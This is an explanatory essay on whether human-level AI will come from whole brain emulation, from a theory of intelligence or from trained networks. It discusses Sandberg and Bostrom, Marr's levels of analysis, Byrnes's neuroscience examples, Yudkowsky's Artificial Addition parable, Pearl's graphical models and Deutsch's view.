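# Brain emulation or a theory of intelligence: which route leads to human-level AI, and when

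## Two routes to human-level AI, and what "understanding" means

Human-level artificial intelligence, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a machine that can do nearly all the cognitive work a person can. Forecasters have long disagreed about how anyone would build it. Some expect engineers to copy a human brain part by part and run the copy on a computer, without needing to know how thought works. Others hold that building a mind requires knowing what a mind does, and that copying one blindly would be the hardest way, if it worked at all.

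The disagreement affects how people forecast when human-level AI will arrive. Forecasters who expect it to come from brain emulation can track the cost of microscopy and computing power, while those who expect it to come from a theory of intelligence have to judge how many insights are still missing. Large language models have complicated both kinds of forecast because they are neither copies of brains nor products of such a theory.

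### Four routes

Whole brain emulation starts from one particular brain. As Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) describe it in *Whole Brain Emulation*, engineers would scan the brain's structure in detail and build a software model so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. A program made from a scan of a retired surveyor, for example, would remember his colleagues and could still read a site plan. The neuroscientist Randal Koene, who named the idea, compares it in McGill University's *Uploading humanity to a computer* to emulating a Macintosh on a PC. The PC has none of the Macintosh's chips, but its emulator reproduces what those chips do to stored bits, so Macintosh programs run on it even if the emulator's author doesn't know how they work.

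Emulation in this sense is stricter than imitation. Sandberg and Bostrom put the difference formally. Take a system with state x, inputs I and outputs O, which changes from one moment to the next by the rules

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

A second system, with its own rules F and G, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance, from nearly the same starting state. It emulates the first if F is also the same as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states, so the internal states must correspond as well as the outputs. No model could meet that standard exactly for a chaotic system, where tiny differences at the start grow without limit, and even three neurons can form a chaotic system. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker test, in which the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise.

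Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, keep the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could reproduce the diarist's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. They also reserve the term "whole brain" for models that include at least 90 per cent of the original brain's neurons.

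The theory-first route starts with an explicit account of what intelligence is, then builds a machine that fits it. The purest example is AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's equation for an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so a working machine would have to approximate it.

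Brain-inspired AI, which writers in this debate often call neuromorphic, borrows principles or algorithms from brains without copying any particular brain. For example, convolutional networks, a standard design for recognising images, have layers of small local feature detectors that follow a scheme neuroscientists had found in the visual cortex of cats.

The remaining route is to train a large neural network on data, with little theory of what the network comes to compute. The network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights slightly, over and over, until the outputs score well against examples. A language model, for instance, learns to predict the next word of a text. Its makers choose the data and write the training procedure, but they do not write, and mostly cannot read, the procedure that the weights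 end up encoding.

The categories overlap, since a convolutional network is also a trained network, and not everyone classifies the routes this way. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, used three routes. His "de novo" AGI included both extensions of machine learning and abstract agents such as AIXI, because programmers build both from the ground up. That grouping suited his question, which was about safety, but a comparison of how much builders have to understand should separate the two, because Hutter can explain why AIXI chooses as it does, while the makers of a language model usually cannot explain its choices. Eth also places the simulation of a generic human brain, rather than a particular person's, between the brain-inspired route and whole brain emulation.

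### Neurons, spikes and connectomes

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other neurons through branched fibres, called dendrites, and sends its own signal out along a longer fibre, the axon. In most brains that signal is a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a millisecond. An axon meets another cell at a synapse, a junction where the pulse usually releases a chemical that makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Much of learning consists of changes in the strength of synapses. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them, and so far complete ones exist only for small animals. It resembles a wiring diagram with many of the component values missing. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that electron microscopy, the usual way of making a connectome, captures very little of the chemistry that determines how strongly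 a synapse acts.

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. An adult fruit fly has about 140,000 in its brain, a mouse 70 to 100 million, and a human about 86 billion, with at least 100 trillion synapses between them. Each step is an increase of several hundred times or more. But neuron count alone is a poor guide to intelligence, since an elephant has an estimated 257 billion. Koene told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that the worm's neurons do such distinct and elaborate jobs that they compare better with 302 separate regions of a human brain than with single human neurons.

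### Three kinds of understanding

Suppose an engineer who has never learned arithmetic wants a second pocket calculator. She opens the first one, traces every wire, and measures how each transistor turns incoming voltages into outgoing ones. Then she connects identical parts in the same arrangement. Her copy adds because the original did, though she may never learn that it adds. She has component understanding, which means she knows how each part turns inputs into outputs. For a brain, the parts would be neurons and synapses. Engineers use the term "system identification" for inferring a part's input-output function from measurements of its signals.

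Even this takes some judgement about what to measure. Koene suggests treating a piece of the brain as a black box and deciding which signals in and out of it are of interest. He notes that on a computer chip, those are the voltages above and below a threshold, and nobody would bother measuring the infrared radiation that the chip also gives off.

A colleague studies the same calculator and works out the procedure: add the rightmost digits, write down the units, and carry any tens into the next column. He has algorithmic understanding. He knows what the parts do together and why the procedure works, so he can build an adding machine out of gears or beads, and he knows where to look if the calculator gives wrong answers.

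A mathematician may never have seen a calculator, but she knows what addition is. Order and grouping make no difference to a sum, and adding zero changes nothing. From such rules, and from the convention that 27 means two tens and seven units, she can derive the carrying procedure herself:

27 + 15 = (10 + 10 + 7) + (10 + 5) = (10 + 10 + 10) + (7 + 5) = 30 + 12 = (30 + 10) + 2 = 42.

Someone who understands that carrying in addition is regrouping can find faster procedures and prove that a machine will be right about sums nobody has tried. The counterpart for minds would be a general theory of intelligence, which would explain what any intelligent system, human or not, achieves and why some procedures achieve it and others fail.

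This division draws heavily on the work of the vision scientist David Marr. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) separated what a system computes and why, the representation and algorithm it uses, and the hardware that carries out the algorithm. His example was a cash register, for which the University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* lists the theory of addition, the carrying of digits, and "wires and transistors". Component understanding is narrower than Marr's hardware level because it covers the parts individually and leaves open how they carry out the algorithm together. A theory at one level can be realised in more than one way at the level below, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls multiple realizability. Someone who knows the carrying procedure can therefore choose the materials, while someone copying an existing machine has to keep to its design, including any accidental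 features.

A person can have one of the three kinds of understanding without the kind below it. The mathematician knows nothing about transistors. Someone who trains a neural network on a million solved sums knows exactly what each unit of the network does, because they specified it, and may also know the laws of arithmetic. But they may have no idea what procedure the network follows or whether it will work on numbers longer than those in the examples.

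### Disputes that turn on the word

Sandberg and Bostrom write that there is "little need for whole-system understanding" in emulation, and that a database of low-level facts about the brain, together with the local rules that update its state, should be enough. They also concede that emulation will require some functional understanding, since researchers have to recognise which data are relevant and test whether a simulation is behaving properly. These claims are compatible because emulation, in their view, requires a thorough understanding of the brain's components and enough knowledge of its workings to check the result, but not a general theory. Eth similarly writes that brain-inspired AI would take more conceptual understanding and emulation more understanding of details.

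Advocates of emulation can accept Marr's argument that nobody will understand perception by thinking only about neurons, any more than they will understand flight by studying only feathers. Their aim is a working brain, and an explanation can come later. Marr's complaint about his own field is more awkward for them. He wrote that researchers had become so absorbed in mechanisms that "they erroneously thought they understood it well enough to build machinery for it". But those researchers were designing new machinery rather than copying a working original, so the complaint is a stronger objection to brain-inspired AI than to emulation.

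Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and a founder of the institute that became MIRI, put the theory-first position bluntly in December 2008. MinibearRex, in *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, later posted a summary of his argument that people commonly fail because they try to create an intelligence without understanding what intelligence is. A reader replied that machine learning routinely produces working algorithms that people do not understand. Yudkowsky wanted a general theory, whereas the reader's example shows only that a builder can do without understanding the algorithm. The example still counts somewhat against him, because scoring a network's guess at the next word does not require a theory of intelligence either.

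Koene would define "understanding" even more loosely. In the MIRI interview he asked, "If we can make a good model of something, is that understanding?" and answered that biologists increasingly treat it as such. By that standard, a finished emulation would count as understanding the brain, and part of the disagreement would be about vocabulary. There would still be the practical question of whether anyone could finish the emulation without a theory to guide them.

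### Where the debate came from

The idea of moving a mind into a machine is much older than the term "whole brain emulation," which Koene proposed in 2000. Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea to the scientist J. D. Bernal in 1929 and credit Ralph Merkle with the first careful technical analysis, in 1989. Merkle predicted that year that a complete map of the human brain's cellular connections was only a few decades away.

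On 26 and 27 May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, brought together specialists in computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology to discuss what emulation would require. They left consciousness, personal identity and ethics aside. Koene, Merkle and the economist Robin Hanson attended. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report listed the assumptions on which emulation depends, and they called it a first draft. Koene later told MIRI that those involved broadly agreed it was not a roadmap, because it dealt almost entirely with scanning the brain's structure and did not address system identification, which means measuring how the brain's components behave.

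In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky took up the argument on the blog Overcoming Bias, debating how AI would arrive and how abruptly it would change the world. Hanson thought emulation was the most likely route. Yudkowsky argued for a theory of intelligence, and in his parable *Artificial Addition* he had already mocked attempts to build adding machines without knowing what addition is. Neither man's preferred route ever attracted a large workforce. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation even now.

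The debate is about whether each route is possible, whether it will succeed first, and when. People often treat an answer to one of these questions as if it settled the others. Whether emulation is possible depends on whether a model can leave out the finest details of the brain and still behave like the original. Even a method certain to succeed in 2200 has little bearing on when human-level AI arrives if another succeeds in 2040, and that other method may well be a trained network, which neither camp had in mind. Predicting a date requires a measurable rate of progress, such as neurons mapped per dollar for emulation, but nobody has found a comparable unit for insights.

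## The case for copying a brain without understanding it

Advocates of emulation reason that a brain's behaviour comes from its parts and how they interact, so a model with the same parts, connected in the same way, should behave the same, whether or not the modeller knows why. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of rhythmic firing across many neurons, which the brain might use to combine separate pieces of information into one concept. If the rhythm arises from the properties of those neurons and their connections, a correct model of them will produce it, even if nobody on the project has heard of it.

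The brain must also be something a computer can imitate. Sandberg and Bostrom rely on the physical Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a computer with enough time and memory can calculate whatever a physical system can compute. The thesis does not limit how much time or memory that might take.

### Scan, translate, simulate

The scan would destroy the brain. Technicians would preserve the tissue, cut it into extremely thin sections and image each one. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, and most specialists at the 2007 workshop settled on a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Scanning requires chemistry, microscopy and enough neuroscience to decide which molecules to stain, because unstained molecules may not show up in the images. The scan would also fail to capture the brain's electrical activity. Sandberg and Bostrom doubt that this matters much, because people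 have recovered after their brain activity stopped temporarily when they nearly drowned in cold water. They expect the emulation to forget only the period just before the scan.

Translation turns the images into a model. Software traces each fibre, finds the synapses, sorts the neurons into types, and gives every component an equation with its own numerical settings, such as the strength of a synapse. This step requires most of the component understanding, such as how a synapse of a given size and chemistry behaves. Sandberg and Bostrom call estimating those settings from images the "hardest and currently least understood issue". Many synapses, for example, are silent. They lack a certain receptor, a protein that detects a chemical signal, and stay inactive until later stimulation switches them on. They look the same as working synapses under an electron microscope, so a program using only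 the images would model them as active. A neuron's shape is also an uncertain guide to its behaviour. For one kind of cell in the cortex, some studies found that shape was related to firing pattern and others found no link.

Running the model requires the least neuroscience. Programmers need a large enough computer and a rough simulation of a body and its surroundings, because people deprived of sensation or movement develop mental deficits within days. To check the result, programmers also need to know what normal sleep, speech and memory look like from the outside.

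A more detailed brain model requires less understanding of how the brain works, but much more computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from a few hundred functional modules down to quantum interactions between molecules. A model made of whole brain regions would run on a modest computer, but its builders would have to know what each region does. A model of individual molecules would require little knowledge beyond known physics, but it would need a computer far larger than anyone can build. Most of the workshop favoured something in between: spiking neurons, neurons with detailed electrical behaviour, or neurons with much of their internal chemistry as well. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the most detailed of these three needs about ten million times as much computing power as the simplest.

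### Hanson's argument from signals

Robin Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* (2016) imagines a society of emulated people, argues from evolution that we should expect neurons to be simple enough to model. Steven Byrnes (2023) quotes Hanson's argument at length in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, then disputes its conclusion.

Hanson argues that a brain's main job is to process signals, and that evolution shaped brains to do it reliably. The physical quantities that carry signals should therefore be well insulated from the far more numerous other processes in the cell. Spikes are especially easy to distinguish from those processes. He takes working artificial ears and eyes as evidence that engineers can reproduce an organ's signals and ignore the rest of it. If science continues at its recent pace, he expects people to understand how individual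 brain cells handle signals "within a millennium at the most". Since the brain's signal processing is the sum of what its cells do, anyone who can emulate a cell can emulate a brain, at a proportionally greater cost.

With a deadline of a thousand years, this argument is about whether copying a brain is possible and has almost no bearing on when it will happen. The comparison with ears is also weaker than it looks, because the designers of an artificial ear knew what an ear was for and could ask the patient whether it worked. Insulation doesn't guarantee simplicity either. If a slow chemical process inside a neuron improves its signalling, that process is part of the signalling, and an emulator has to model it too.

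### What has to be true

Sandberg and Bostrom wanted a plan that experiments could prove wrong, so they listed what it takes for granted.

| Assumption | What it claims | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Computability | A computer can calculate everything in the brain that affects behaviour | No ordinary computer could run a faithful copy, however good the scan |
| Non-organicism | Knowing the parts and their interactions is enough | Builders would have to understand the whole brain before copying it |
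| Scale separation | Below some level of detail, a summary of the parts gives the same large-scale behaviour | The model would need ever finer detail, and emulation would be infeasible |
| Component tractability | Researchers can understand the parts at that level well enough to model them accurately | They would have a map of the brain without the rules that make it run |
| Simulation tractability | A computer that somebody could actually build can run the model | The emulation would exist only on paper |
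| Brain-centredness | The model needs the brain and some of the body, but not all of it | Scanning and modelling would have to cover much more of the body |

They add that an emulation good enough to do a person's job would not depend on any strong claim about consciousness.

Scale separation is the assumption most open to doubt. Physicists can predict how a laser's light builds up and dies away without following each atom, because the atoms act on a much smaller and faster scale. Turbulent fluid has no such gap, and small eddies change large ones. Stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses, which suggests that brains are sensitive to small events. That is a reason to model individual neurons, but it does not show that an emulation must include the molecules inside them. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest modelling the same piece of tissue at several resolutions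 to find out how much detail one can remove before the model's behaviour changes.

Koene accepted nearly all of these assumptions when MIRI asked him about them in 2014. He answered "Yes-ish" on scale separation. He suspected that most of the work could proceed at one level, with finer measurements in some places. He also thought that brains have mechanisms that make them predictable, such as redundant groups of neurons that carry the same message.

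Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that human-level AI is impossible. They hold that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system, and that a machine could match it only by emulating that system. They also argue that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that would let it run on a computer. William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, replied in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024) that they had shown emulation to be impractical with present mathematics, which leaves open what other kinds of theory might do. He added that a perfect model might be unnecessary, or even unhelpful.

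The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis has likewise called emulation incomputable, arguing that the most important features of consciousness come from unpredictable interactions among billions of cells. Koene told MIRI in reply that billions of model components could also interact unpredictably, and that Nicolelis had given no evidence that the difference mattered. Koene's argument is stronger. Nobody can predict exactly what a living person will do, and an emulation only has to behave as that person plausibly might. Landgrebe and Smith's other premise is just as doubtful, since a machine might match human abilities through a different mechanism, as trained networks already do at many tasks.

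### A box that remembers the morning

Koene's own complaint about the 2008 report was that it left out system identification, the step of inferring what each part does from its recorded inputs and outputs. His proof of principle is Ted Berger's work on an artificial hippocampus, the brain region that helps to form memories. Berger describes the region's behaviour with a Volterra expansion, which writes the present output as a sum of contributions from past inputs, taken singly, in pairs and so on:

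y(t) = k₀ + Σ k₁(a) u(t−a) + Σ k₂(a,b) u(t−a) u(t−b) + …

Here u is the input, y is the output, a and b are delays, and the k's are numbers that researchers fit to recordings. Researchers also have to choose the longest delay, and an example shows why this choice matters.

Suppose a box receives pulses on one wire and emits pulses on another. Its rule, which the engineer does not know, is

y(t) = u(t) × (1 + s(t)).

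Let u(t) be the number of pulses arriving in minute t. The hidden quantity s(t) is 1 if a burst of pulses arrived between three and eight hours earlier, and 0 otherwise. On Monday she tests the box for ten minutes and gets one pulse out for each pulse in. On Tuesday a burst reaches the box at breakfast, and at noon the same test gives two pulses out for each pulse in. If she averages the two days, she gets 1.5 pulses out for each pulse in, a ratio the box never produces. She can't discover the rule from any ten-minute test, because everything she controls is the same on both days.

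She could lengthen her records to eight hours and try every history. If she asks only whether a burst arrived in each hour, there are 2⁸ = 256 histories, and giving each its own eight-hour run takes 2,048 hours, or 85 days. Asking about each minute instead gives 2⁴⁸⁰ histories, or about 10¹⁴⁴, which is too many to try. A Volterra expansion limited to single minutes and pairs of minutes reduces the problem to about 116,000 numbers, but it may miss something more complicated that the box does. With spikes timed to the millisecond, the pairs alone would require some 400 trillion numbers.

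A better way is to look inside the component. Something physical must carry s from breakfast to noon, perhaps a protein that changes shape and later changes back. Once she can measure that protein, she can predict the output without knowing anything about the morning. Dependence on inputs from hours ago therefore doesn't rule out component understanding in principle, because a component's present state reflects every past input that still affects its output. But she has to find out that the protein exists, and a standard electron microscope image probably wouldn't reveal it.

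### Byrnes's eight examples

Byrnes thinks that brains are full of such boxes. He compares two imaginary programs. The first is a huge list of numbered neurons, with the properties of each and the type of every synapse between them, and he does not believe anyone will get it to work. The second is written after researchers have worked out the brain's learning algorithms, so its code has readable labels such as "value function". Only the data from the scan, which hold one person's memories and desires, are illegible. Both projects would begin with a human connectome, which Byrnes expects to be the slow and expensive part. The first team would then measure the input-output behaviour of every kind of neuron, while the second would work out what the circuits are for and go back to the tissue if the scan had missed something.

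His most detailed example is the release of milk during suckling. Every few minutes, oxytocin neurons in the hypothalamus fire together in a burst, and each burst releases a pulse of oxytocin, the hormone that makes milk flow. This is easy to describe, but the neuroscientist Gareth Leng and others spent decades explaining how the cells do it, even though these neurons were unusually easy to study and the researchers knew exactly what behaviour they were trying to reproduce. No synapses or electrical junctions linked the cells, so it was unclear what kept them in time. In the model Leng published in 2008, the cells release oxytocin and another chemical from their dendrites, which normally receive signals, and the chemicals spread through the surrounding tissue.

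An animal that feels sick hours after trying a new food can learn to avoid its taste. Adaikkan and Rosenblum reported in 2015 that a new taste sets off two chemical changes in certain neurons of the cortex. Both begin within 15 to 30 minutes. One wears off after about three hours and the other after about eight. Someone who assumed those neurons respond only to the last few seconds of input would be making the same mistake as the engineer with her ten-minute tests.

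Four more examples are about odd or slow components:

- In the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, some synapses join three neurons instead of two, and one of the three uses a dendrite as its output.
- Metabotropic receptors set off chains of reactions inside a neuron, which can change how it learns or which genes it uses, over almost any length of time.
- Neurons can store information in the cell nucleus by changing the activity of genes. Byrnes thinks most learning happens at synapses, but he does not think an emulator could ignore the nucleus.
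- Astrocytes, which are brain cells but not neurons, switch genes on and off in a daily rhythm that influences when an animal is active.

The last two are small nervous systems that have resisted complete modelling: the worm *C. elegans* and a group of about thirty neurons in the crustacean stomach system. Byrnes writes that decades of work have not fully revealed how the crustacean circuit functions, relying on a passage in *The Idea of the Brain* that he had not checked. Sandberg and Bostrom had cited the lobster's version as a rare case in which models were not far simpler than the real thing. Both descriptions could be right, because researchers can model a circuit in detail without fully understanding how it works. The example is therefore weaker evidence against emulation than it first appears, since advocates never claimed they would be able to explain the brain.

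Byrnes draws a more general argument from the odd synapses in the thalamus. He suspects that the number of component types an emulator must characterise is about equal to the number of functional circuits a reverse engineer must understand. People who favour emulation may imagine that there are far fewer component types than circuits, because they think evolution built a huge variety of circuits from a few standard parts. Byrnes thinks the number of circuits is at most in the low thousands, because the genome has only about 20,000 protein-coding genes to specify the brain's algorithms along with the rest of the body.

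The same genes also specify the types of neurons and synapses, so this argument limits N as well as M. Even if N and M were equal, characterising the parts and understanding the circuits would not take equal work. Once a laboratory has a procedure for characterising one type of neuron, it can buy more machines and run the procedure on others, while every new circuit may be a new puzzle. Sandberg and Bostrom expected extra money to speed up scanning and computing much more readily than neuroscientific understanding. That advantage shrinks if each type of part has its own peculiarities and needs its own procedure, and Byrnes's list gives some reason to expect this.

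The eight examples show that an emulation project would depend on a great many discoveries of this kind, but not that emulation without reverse engineering is impossible. Leng built a model of the milk reflex from the cells up, and Adaikkan and Rosenblum found the slow chemistry. Even the metabotropic receptors are limited in number. Sandberg and Bostrom counted about 800 receptors of that family in the human genome, roughly half of them for the senses, and in 2008 researchers were matching seven or eight a year with the chemicals that trigger them.

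More seriously, a team copying a brain without understanding it might also fail to notice when a component was missing. Byrnes argues that until a simulation reproduces the right behaviour, its builders just have a bad model and no clue how to fix it. Even when the match looks good, they cannot tell whether it is good enough unless they know what the component is supposed to do. Someone who understood why a neuron changes its gene activity could judge what the model would lose by leaving the change out, and might find an easier substitute.

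### Measuring the parts at scale

Defenders can reply that they will measure far more than a wiring diagram and test the resulting models on small pieces of tissue. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart of MIRI and the researcher known as davidad discuss a similar plan.

Part of the case for copying a brain without understanding it is that an emulator may be able to leave out much of the slow machinery inside the cell. People can react in a fraction of a second, so their neurons must respond even faster, and chemicals cannot diffuse far in that time. Quick thinking must therefore depend on electrical events at cell membranes and on chemicals crossing the tiny gap at a synapse. The emulator would need data on the proteins in the membranes as well as the membranes' shape, because the proteins determine how the membranes respond. The plan calls for labelling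 many kinds of these proteins throughout the brain. One participant thought it about 70 per cent likely that the membrane proteins would be an obstacle, and about 30 per cent likely that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, would be.

Readers objected that much of what makes people useful takes longer than a reaction, including learning, which often takes hours. One commenter pointed out that worms store some of what they learn in proteins inside individual neurons. Davidad conceded that emulations made by any process he knew of "would probably be unable to learn or form memories". This is a large concession if the goal is human-level AI, because a copy of an accountant that could not form memories might answer questions about the tax rules she knew when she was scanned but could not learn the next year's rules.

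The participants also discussed how to tell whether a model is good enough. One proposal uses organoids, which are small, lab-grown clusters of human brain cells. Researchers would record an organoid's cells as they fired, then slice and scan it, and check whether a model built from the scan predicts the recorded activity. They could repeat this many times without any theory of what the cells are for, which partly answers Byrnes's objection. But an organoid has no function to perform, so a model might reproduce its firing and still omit something that matters in a working brain.

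Sandberg suggested a test for the software as well. Programmers would take an artificial network that performs a known computation, convert it into realistic model neurons, generate fake scans of them, and see whether the pipeline could recover the original. The fake scans would contain only the complications that somebody thought to include, so the test could miss problems that real tissue would cause.

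Good agreement with data can also mislead. One participant worried that endlessly adjusting a flexible model's parameters could make it fit the measurements well even though it is wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom had described a case of this in single neurons, where different combinations of electrical settings produced the same activity.

### Training a network on a brain's behaviour

Another reply is to skip most of the biology. A commenter on Byrnes's post proposed functional distillation, or training an artificial network to reproduce what a brain does. For a mouse, researchers would fill a laboratory with cameras and sensors, record the animal, and train a network to make a simulated mouse body behave the same way. A second network would learn to predict the first network's settings from brain scans, and the two could then work together. The commenter thought neuroscience would help researchers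 choose the network's design but was not strictly necessary. The dialogue about davidad's plan describes a variant in which a large network learns to predict neural activity much as a language model learns to predict words.

Functional distillation tries to reproduce only the brain's outputs or recorded internal signals, so the result is a simulation rather than an emulation. There would also be no guarantee of how it would behave outside its training data. Thiergart worried that such a network might match the brain's inputs and outputs while working quite differently inside, and then behave unpredictably in new situations. Another participant thought a model built from the brain's physical structure would be safer in this respect, because its predictions would follow from the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

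The difference is clearest for memories, as it was for the language model trained on a diary. If researchers record a retired surveyor's brain activity for a year and he never thinks about a bridge he inspected in 1974, a network trained on the recordings could only guess at the bridge. A sufficiently detailed scan of his synapses might capture the memory. Adding scan data to the training could narrow the gap if the network had learned from other brains how such memories appear in tissue.

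This also suggests a way to check either kind of copy. The scan destroys the original, so researchers would have to collect the surveyor's answers beforehand to compare with the copy's, and keep them out of the training data. For animals, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest teaching the animal something before the scan and testing whether the emulation still knows it. A copy could pass tests of memory and still be unable to learn, so it would also have to pick up new skills at roughly the original's pace.

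If the aim is human-level AI rather than a copy of the surveyor, the missing bridge hardly matters. A distilled network that could do nearly all the cognitive work a person can would count as human-level AI, even if it remembered nothing of his life. But its abilities would come from training rather than from a faithful copy of his brain, so this would be the trained-network route, with brain recordings as an unusual and expensive kind of training data.

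## The case that a theory of intelligence must come first

Plans to copy a brain aim to build a mind without first explaining how one works, which made Yudkowsky suspicious of them. His best-known statement of this view is *Artificial Addition* (2007), a parable about a world whose people can add but have no idea how they do it.

### Calculators that stop at a hundred

The people in the story evolved the ability to count and add sheep, just as real people evolved the ability to see, but nobody has worked out the laws of arithmetic. Their pocket calculators hold a giant table of sums that expert "Artificial Arithmeticians" typed in by hand. The table only covers starting values from zero to a hundred, so entering two hundred plus two hundred produces an error message. Engineers have built narrow machines for the numbers between twenty and thirty, but no general one, and the leading experts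 expect a calculator that adds as well as a twelve-year-old to take at least a century.

Some people propose storing more sums. Others want a machine that learns how numbers relate by looking at sets of apples, as a child does, or one that understands ordinary language and can learn sums from the web. Some suggest copying evolution, and others hope that arithmetic will emerge from a complex enough system. Another person blames weak hardware and uses Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power, to predict that calculators will match the brain between 4:00 and 4:30 a.m. on 27 April 2031. One would scan a human brain neuron by neuron and simulate the circuits that add. Another thinks the scan is unnecessary because people can train neural networks to do arithmetic without ever understanding it themselves. The pessimists cite Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems,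 or say that the nature of arithmetic is too hard for humans to understand.

They are all missing the method for addition. A computer's processor can add two large numbers because it treats each one as an ordered row of digits and applies a short rule for combining digits that works for every sum.

Yudkowsky's first moral is that the calculators can only play back facts that people worked out elsewhere, so they fail on any question outside the table. His second is that the people proposing solutions are avoiding a gap in their own knowledge. Those who call arithmetic "emergent" and those who call it unknowable both fail to admit that they lack an insight somebody could have. Finding it might take years of apparently fruitless work, and he thought that neither universities nor venture capitalists would pay for that.

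### What the parable takes for granted

Addition suits Yudkowsky's purpose because a short rule produces a vast number of sums. A table for the numbers from zero to a hundred holds 101 × 101 = 10,201 sums, and a table for numbers up to a million would hold about a trillion. The method children learn at school needs only the 100 sums of two single digits and the instruction to carry, and it works for numbers of any length. The parable applies to AI only if intelligence also has a compact core, far simpler than the things intelligent people say and do.

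Intelligence might have no such core. If it consists of several hundred special-purpose tricks, then adding them one at a time is the right way to build it, and the people extending the table are making progress. Byrnes's guess that the brain has at most a few thousand functional circuits fits either possibility.

Yudkowsky also has to assume that people can discover the core by thinking hard about it, and that every way around it fails. The second assumption is doubtful even within his story. The people in it can add, although evolution had no theory of arithmetic when it produced them. A faithful simulation of the circuits they use would add as well. It would use vastly more computation than a calculator and make the mistakes a tired person makes, but it could add two hundred and two hundred. Another proposal in the story is to train a network, and real networks have since learned arithmetic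 that nobody programmed into them.

The parable is funny because we know that addition has a short rule. Someone living in that world would have no way of knowing this, and we are in the same position with intelligence.

### The burglar alarm and the earthquake

Yudkowsky's evidence from real AI research is computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on graphical models, diagrams of what influences what, with probabilities attached. If a woman's burglar alarm goes off, she concludes that there was probably a burglar. If she then hears that a small earthquake shook her street, she decides that there probably wasn't a burglar, because the earthquake could have set off the alarm.

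In standard first-order logic, adding facts never cancels a conclusion, so if "alarm" implies "burglar", then "alarm and earthquake" implies "burglar" too. Researchers invented dozens of "non-monotonic" logics, in which a new fact can cancel an old conclusion. They could write "burglar, unless there was an earthquake", but if a neighbour then reported a man on a ladder, they would have to add an exception to that exception.

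A graphical model handles this with two arrows, one from burglar to alarm and one from earthquake to alarm. To see how, suppose burglars come on one night in 1,000 and earthquakes on one night in 5,000, independently of each other. Either one always sets off the alarm, and nothing else does. Five million nights would bring about 5,000 burglaries and 1,000 earthquakes, with both on a single night, so the alarm would ring on 5,999 nights. The probabilities are then

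P(burglar | alarm) = 5,000 / 5,999 ≈ 83 per cent

P(burglar | alarm and earthquake) = 1 / 1,000 = 0.1 per cent.

The second figure is the chance of a burglar on any night, because the earthquake already accounts for the noise. The programmer didn't have to write a special rule for earthquakes to get this result. If the neighbour reports a man on a ladder, the programmer adds an arrow from burglar to report, and the probability of a burglar goes back up.

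The diagrams are also compact. Listing the probability of every combination of 30 yes-or-no facts takes 2³⁰ − 1 numbers, or about a billion. If each fact depends directly on at most three others, a graphical model needs at most 240 numbers, 8 for each fact.

Pearl's models are good evidence that researchers can spend years patching a system when they need a better idea. Yudkowsky also uses them to explain exactly why the older logics had the wrong properties for the job. But finding a compact solution to one problem in one part of reasoning falls far short of showing that intelligence has one. A programmer still has to decide which facts belong in the diagram, and knowing what is relevant may be a large part of intelligence.

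### Deutsch's missing philosophy

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computation, made a more sweeping case in *Creative Blocks*, an Aeon essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) carried in shortened form. He wrote that AGI research had made no progress in six decades, and that nobody in 2012 was better at programming an AGI than Alan Turing would have been. He blamed bad philosophy. In his view, people are distinguished by their ability to create new explanations, which they do by guessing and then criticising their guesses, as the philosopher Karl Popper described. He therefore considered programmers who try to turn experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas as misguided as doctors who treated infections by balancing the bodily humours. The blog post *Aeon Magazine* (2014) quotes him as saying that expecting an AGI without first understanding in detail how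 it works is like expecting skyscrapers to fly if we build them tall enough.

Deutsch (2019) later made the claim more general, arguing that every thinking entity, biological or artificial, must create explanatory knowledge in fundamentally the same way. This is the purest form of the compact-core premise. If he is right, there is one process to understand, and any machine without it isn't thinking.

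He argues from genetics that "just a single idea" might stand between researchers and AGI, although it would have to be one of the best ideas ever. Humans can create explanations and apes cannot, he says, so the information for this ability must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA.

This doesn't follow, because the DNA differences turn something very like a chimpanzee into a human, and nobody knows how to build a chimpanzee. A small genetic change also doesn't have to contain an idea. It could be a few genes that made the brain grow for longer, in which case engineers should build something bigger. Deutsch rules this out by assuming that human thought differs in kind from ape thought, which is the point in dispute.

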